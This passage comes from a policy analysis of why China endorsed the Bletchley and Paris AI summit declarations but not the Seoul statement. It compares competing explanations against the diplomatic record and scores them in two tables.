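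That only slightly favours the forum explanation over the commitment one. A sponsor can call for others to pool resources without committing to anything itself, and Beijing may have become more comfortable with shared testing in the two years after Seoul.

### Commitments that others could check

Jordan Schneider put the commitment explanation to Clifford in an interview. Schneider said Bletchley had been an "easy case", since it is not hard to get people to agree that a new technology is a big deal, and that the hard part would come when governments tried to set limits. Clifford thought this was fair.

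Dutch minister Ruben Brekelmans described the military AI summits in much the same way. At the second summit, in September 2024, he said that the previous year had been about "creating shared understanding" and that "now we are getting more towards action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. China had endorsed the first summit's document but did not endorse the second's.

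Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, gives a deeper reason for such behaviour. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he argues that the Chinese government would see any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as a form of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

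A risk threshold can look like a first step toward such a limit. The Independent reported that the countries in Seoul would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". If Chinese officials thought as McGuire says they do, they would have read the draft the same way, even though it was not binding.

They might also have worried about what outside evaluators would find. Sheehan says testing for frontier risks at Chinese laboratories was still "nowhere near" the American level in May 2026. He thinks this is partly because Chinese developers already have so many compliance duties that they do little voluntary testing. If the gap was as wide in 2024, a promise to promote external evaluations would have drawn attention to it.

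This explanation fits China's decisions to endorse the Bletchley and Paris declarations and stay out of the Seoul one. It explains less well why China also stayed out of the American declaration on military AI and the A Coruña text, which consist mostly of principles. The Shanghai action plan of July 2025 also proposed safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, so Beijing has no general aversion to shared testing. The claim therefore has to be narrowed to say that China avoids commitments other governments have designed. That version is hard to tell apart from the forum explanation.

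One piece of evidence favours the commitment explanation on its own. The Chinese companies' commitments of December 2024 played down thresholds, although their drafters had no foreign club to object to.

### The dispute over good faith

Some analysts saw China's endorsement at Bletchley as the start of a convergence. Richard Ghiasy of Leiden University told the South China Morning Post it was "very significant" that the two biggest technology powers had put aside their differences (Sim, *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*). On 9 May 2024, less than two weeks before the Seoul ministers met, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI challenged influential people who argued that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them.

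Scott Singer of Carnegie made the fullest case for a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western views of frontier risk in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024), published five months after Seoul. He cites calls from Li Qiang and Wang Yi for measures against loss of human control, and a study guide to the party's July 2024 decisions, edited by Xi and three advisers, that links AI safety to national security. Singer also writes that China's leaders "repeatedly praise" Bletchley, but he quotes none of them doing so, and the Chinese officials who spoke around the time of the summit said almost nothing about the declaration.

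People who have met privately with Chinese counterparts report similar concern. R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security, said on a Brookings podcast that "mutual anxiety" about the technology's effects seems to unite the two countries.

McGuire agrees that the Chinese and American governments share an interest, since both would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States, uses safety dialogues to seek technology, and would probably not keep an agreement that constrained it. In 2023, Drexel reported the same frustration among American diplomats, who complained that China "chronically subordinates" common problems such as climate change and space debris to its contest with America.

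The two camps agree on more of the facts than they first appear to. Singer and McGuire give nearly the same account of Geneva, in which American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats who wanted to talk about chips. McGuire takes this as a sign of bad faith. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), which replies to McGuire and others, treats it as a mismatch between delegations that better planning could prevent.

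Both interpretations rely on American descriptions of who was in the room. According to the Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting. One of his American counterparts, Seth Center, was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Both sides therefore had foreign policy officials in charge. Governments normally send diplomats to intergovernmental meetings, so what the Chinese chose to raise there is better evidence for McGuire's view.

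They also disagree about the nuclear understanding of November 2024. McGuire calls it sensible but probably "a class of one", because neither side had to give up anything it wanted to keep. MacCarthy and Schonander almost agree on that point, noting that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But they see it as a model for future understandings, because neither side's restraint depended on the other's.

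China could endorse the Bletchley Declaration because it already accepted what was in it, without trusting Britain or giving anything up. The endorsement can therefore be sincere without showing how China would behave under an agreement that limited it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rightly pointed out in 2023 that rivals can cooperate without good relations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear non-proliferation. But that cooperation served both superpowers' interest in keeping the weapons from others.

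McGuire is persuasive on binding limits, in which China has so far shown no interest. His argument explains Seoul less well, because ministers there were planning to discuss thresholds and nobody proposed a limit that would have bound China. Singer has good evidence of real concern, but that concern did not lead China to endorse the Seoul text. By 2026 he too rejected any trade of chips for safety, and argued instead for a narrow dialogue on testing. He thought this dialogue had become possible because China had begun to invest more in safety. His example was the Shanghai AI Laboratory's own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's.

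### Scoring the explanations

The first table compares each explanation with what China did at the three summits.

| Explanation | Bletchley: endorsed | Seoul: did not endorse | Paris: endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Forum | Fails in its simple form; fits if Beijing objects only when the club's programme is in the text | Fits | Fits |
| Rivalry | Fails; new chip controls had come two weeks earlier | Fits | Unclear; Beijing may not have known that the United States would refuse |
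| Capacity and procedure | Fits | Fits at first, but China could have joined later | Fits |
| Reputation | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Risk wording | Fails | Fits | Fits |

An explanation can easily score well when there are only three choices to explain. The second table uses the wider set of cases, including China's own texts.

| Explanation | Cases in favour | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Endorsed the general military Call to Action, the UN resolution and the New Delhi text; stayed out of the more detailed military Blueprint; Chinese companies played down thresholds | Stayed out of the American military declaration and the A Coruña text, which are mostly principles; proposed mutually recognised testing itself |
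| Forum | Co-sponsored an American text at the UN; stayed out of the American military declaration; a Chinese think tank proposed pooled evaluation at a UN agency's summit | Endorsed the Call to Action and the New Delhi text, neither of which came from the UN |
| Rivalry | Complained about chips in Geneva; stayed out of the American military declaration | Co-sponsored the American resolution; reached an understanding with Biden in Lima |
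| Capacity and procedure | Rival Chinese bodies took until 2025 to form CnAISDA | Stayed out of three military texts in which a safety institute had no obvious part |
| Reputation | Endorsed the UN resolution and the New Delhi text, which cost little | Declined in A Coruña when the United States did too |
| Risk wording | Mild language in the Shanghai conference statements | Official safety guidance in 2026 discussed catastrophic risk and loss of control |

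Only the risk-wording explanation can be dropped altogether. Reputation explains why China endorsed the Bletchley and Paris declarations, but it does not explain China's choice at Seoul. Rivalry can't have been decisive in general, though it may have made Beijing less generous in the month of the Geneva talks. The capacity explanation fits the summits well, and the version in which China's policy was unsettled is hard to rule out.

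The commitment explanation scores best, with the repaired forum explanation close behind, and the two are compatible. The Seoul ministers' statement set out plans for specific work on testing, and other governments had designed that work in meetings without China. China might have accepted either feature alone. A combined account would be that Beijing likes to endorse texts when it gives up little by doing so, that both features of the Seoul text meant giving up more, and that a quarrel over chips the week before gave it little reason to be accommodating. This is the most plausible reading of the record, but it shares a weakness with all combined explanations, since a long enough list of causes can fit any outcome.

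### What would separate them

A draft of the Seoul statement with Chinese edits would be the most useful discovery. Different edits would favour different explanations:

- If China tried to delete the thresholds and the target date but left the safety institutes alone, commitment was probably the main concern.
- If it tried to move the work from the institutes to a UN body and kept the thresholds, the forum explanation would be stronger.
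- A request for a sentence against export controls would favour rivalry.
- A reply that ministries needed more time, with no edits, would favour capacity and procedure.
- An attempt to soften "severe risks" or delete the passage on deceptive models would revive a narrow version of the risk-wording explanation.

Even that draft could mislead, because governments often ask for changes they don't need so they can drop them later. A message in which China told the hosts which unmet request had decided the matter would be better evidence. The British and Korean officials who handled the replies may know whether such a message exists, but neither government has published one. It would also help to know whether anyone offered China a place in the network of safety institutes, and how China responded.

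A future text could also help test the forum and commitment explanations if it included detailed work on testing and came from a forum where China took a full part in the drafting without controlling it. China has not yet been offered such a text. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states together for the first time in July 2026, meets again in New York in May 2027. If it produced a text with thresholds and shared evaluations and China still did not endorse it, the forum explanation would be hard to defend. If China did endorse it, that would count against the commitment explanation.
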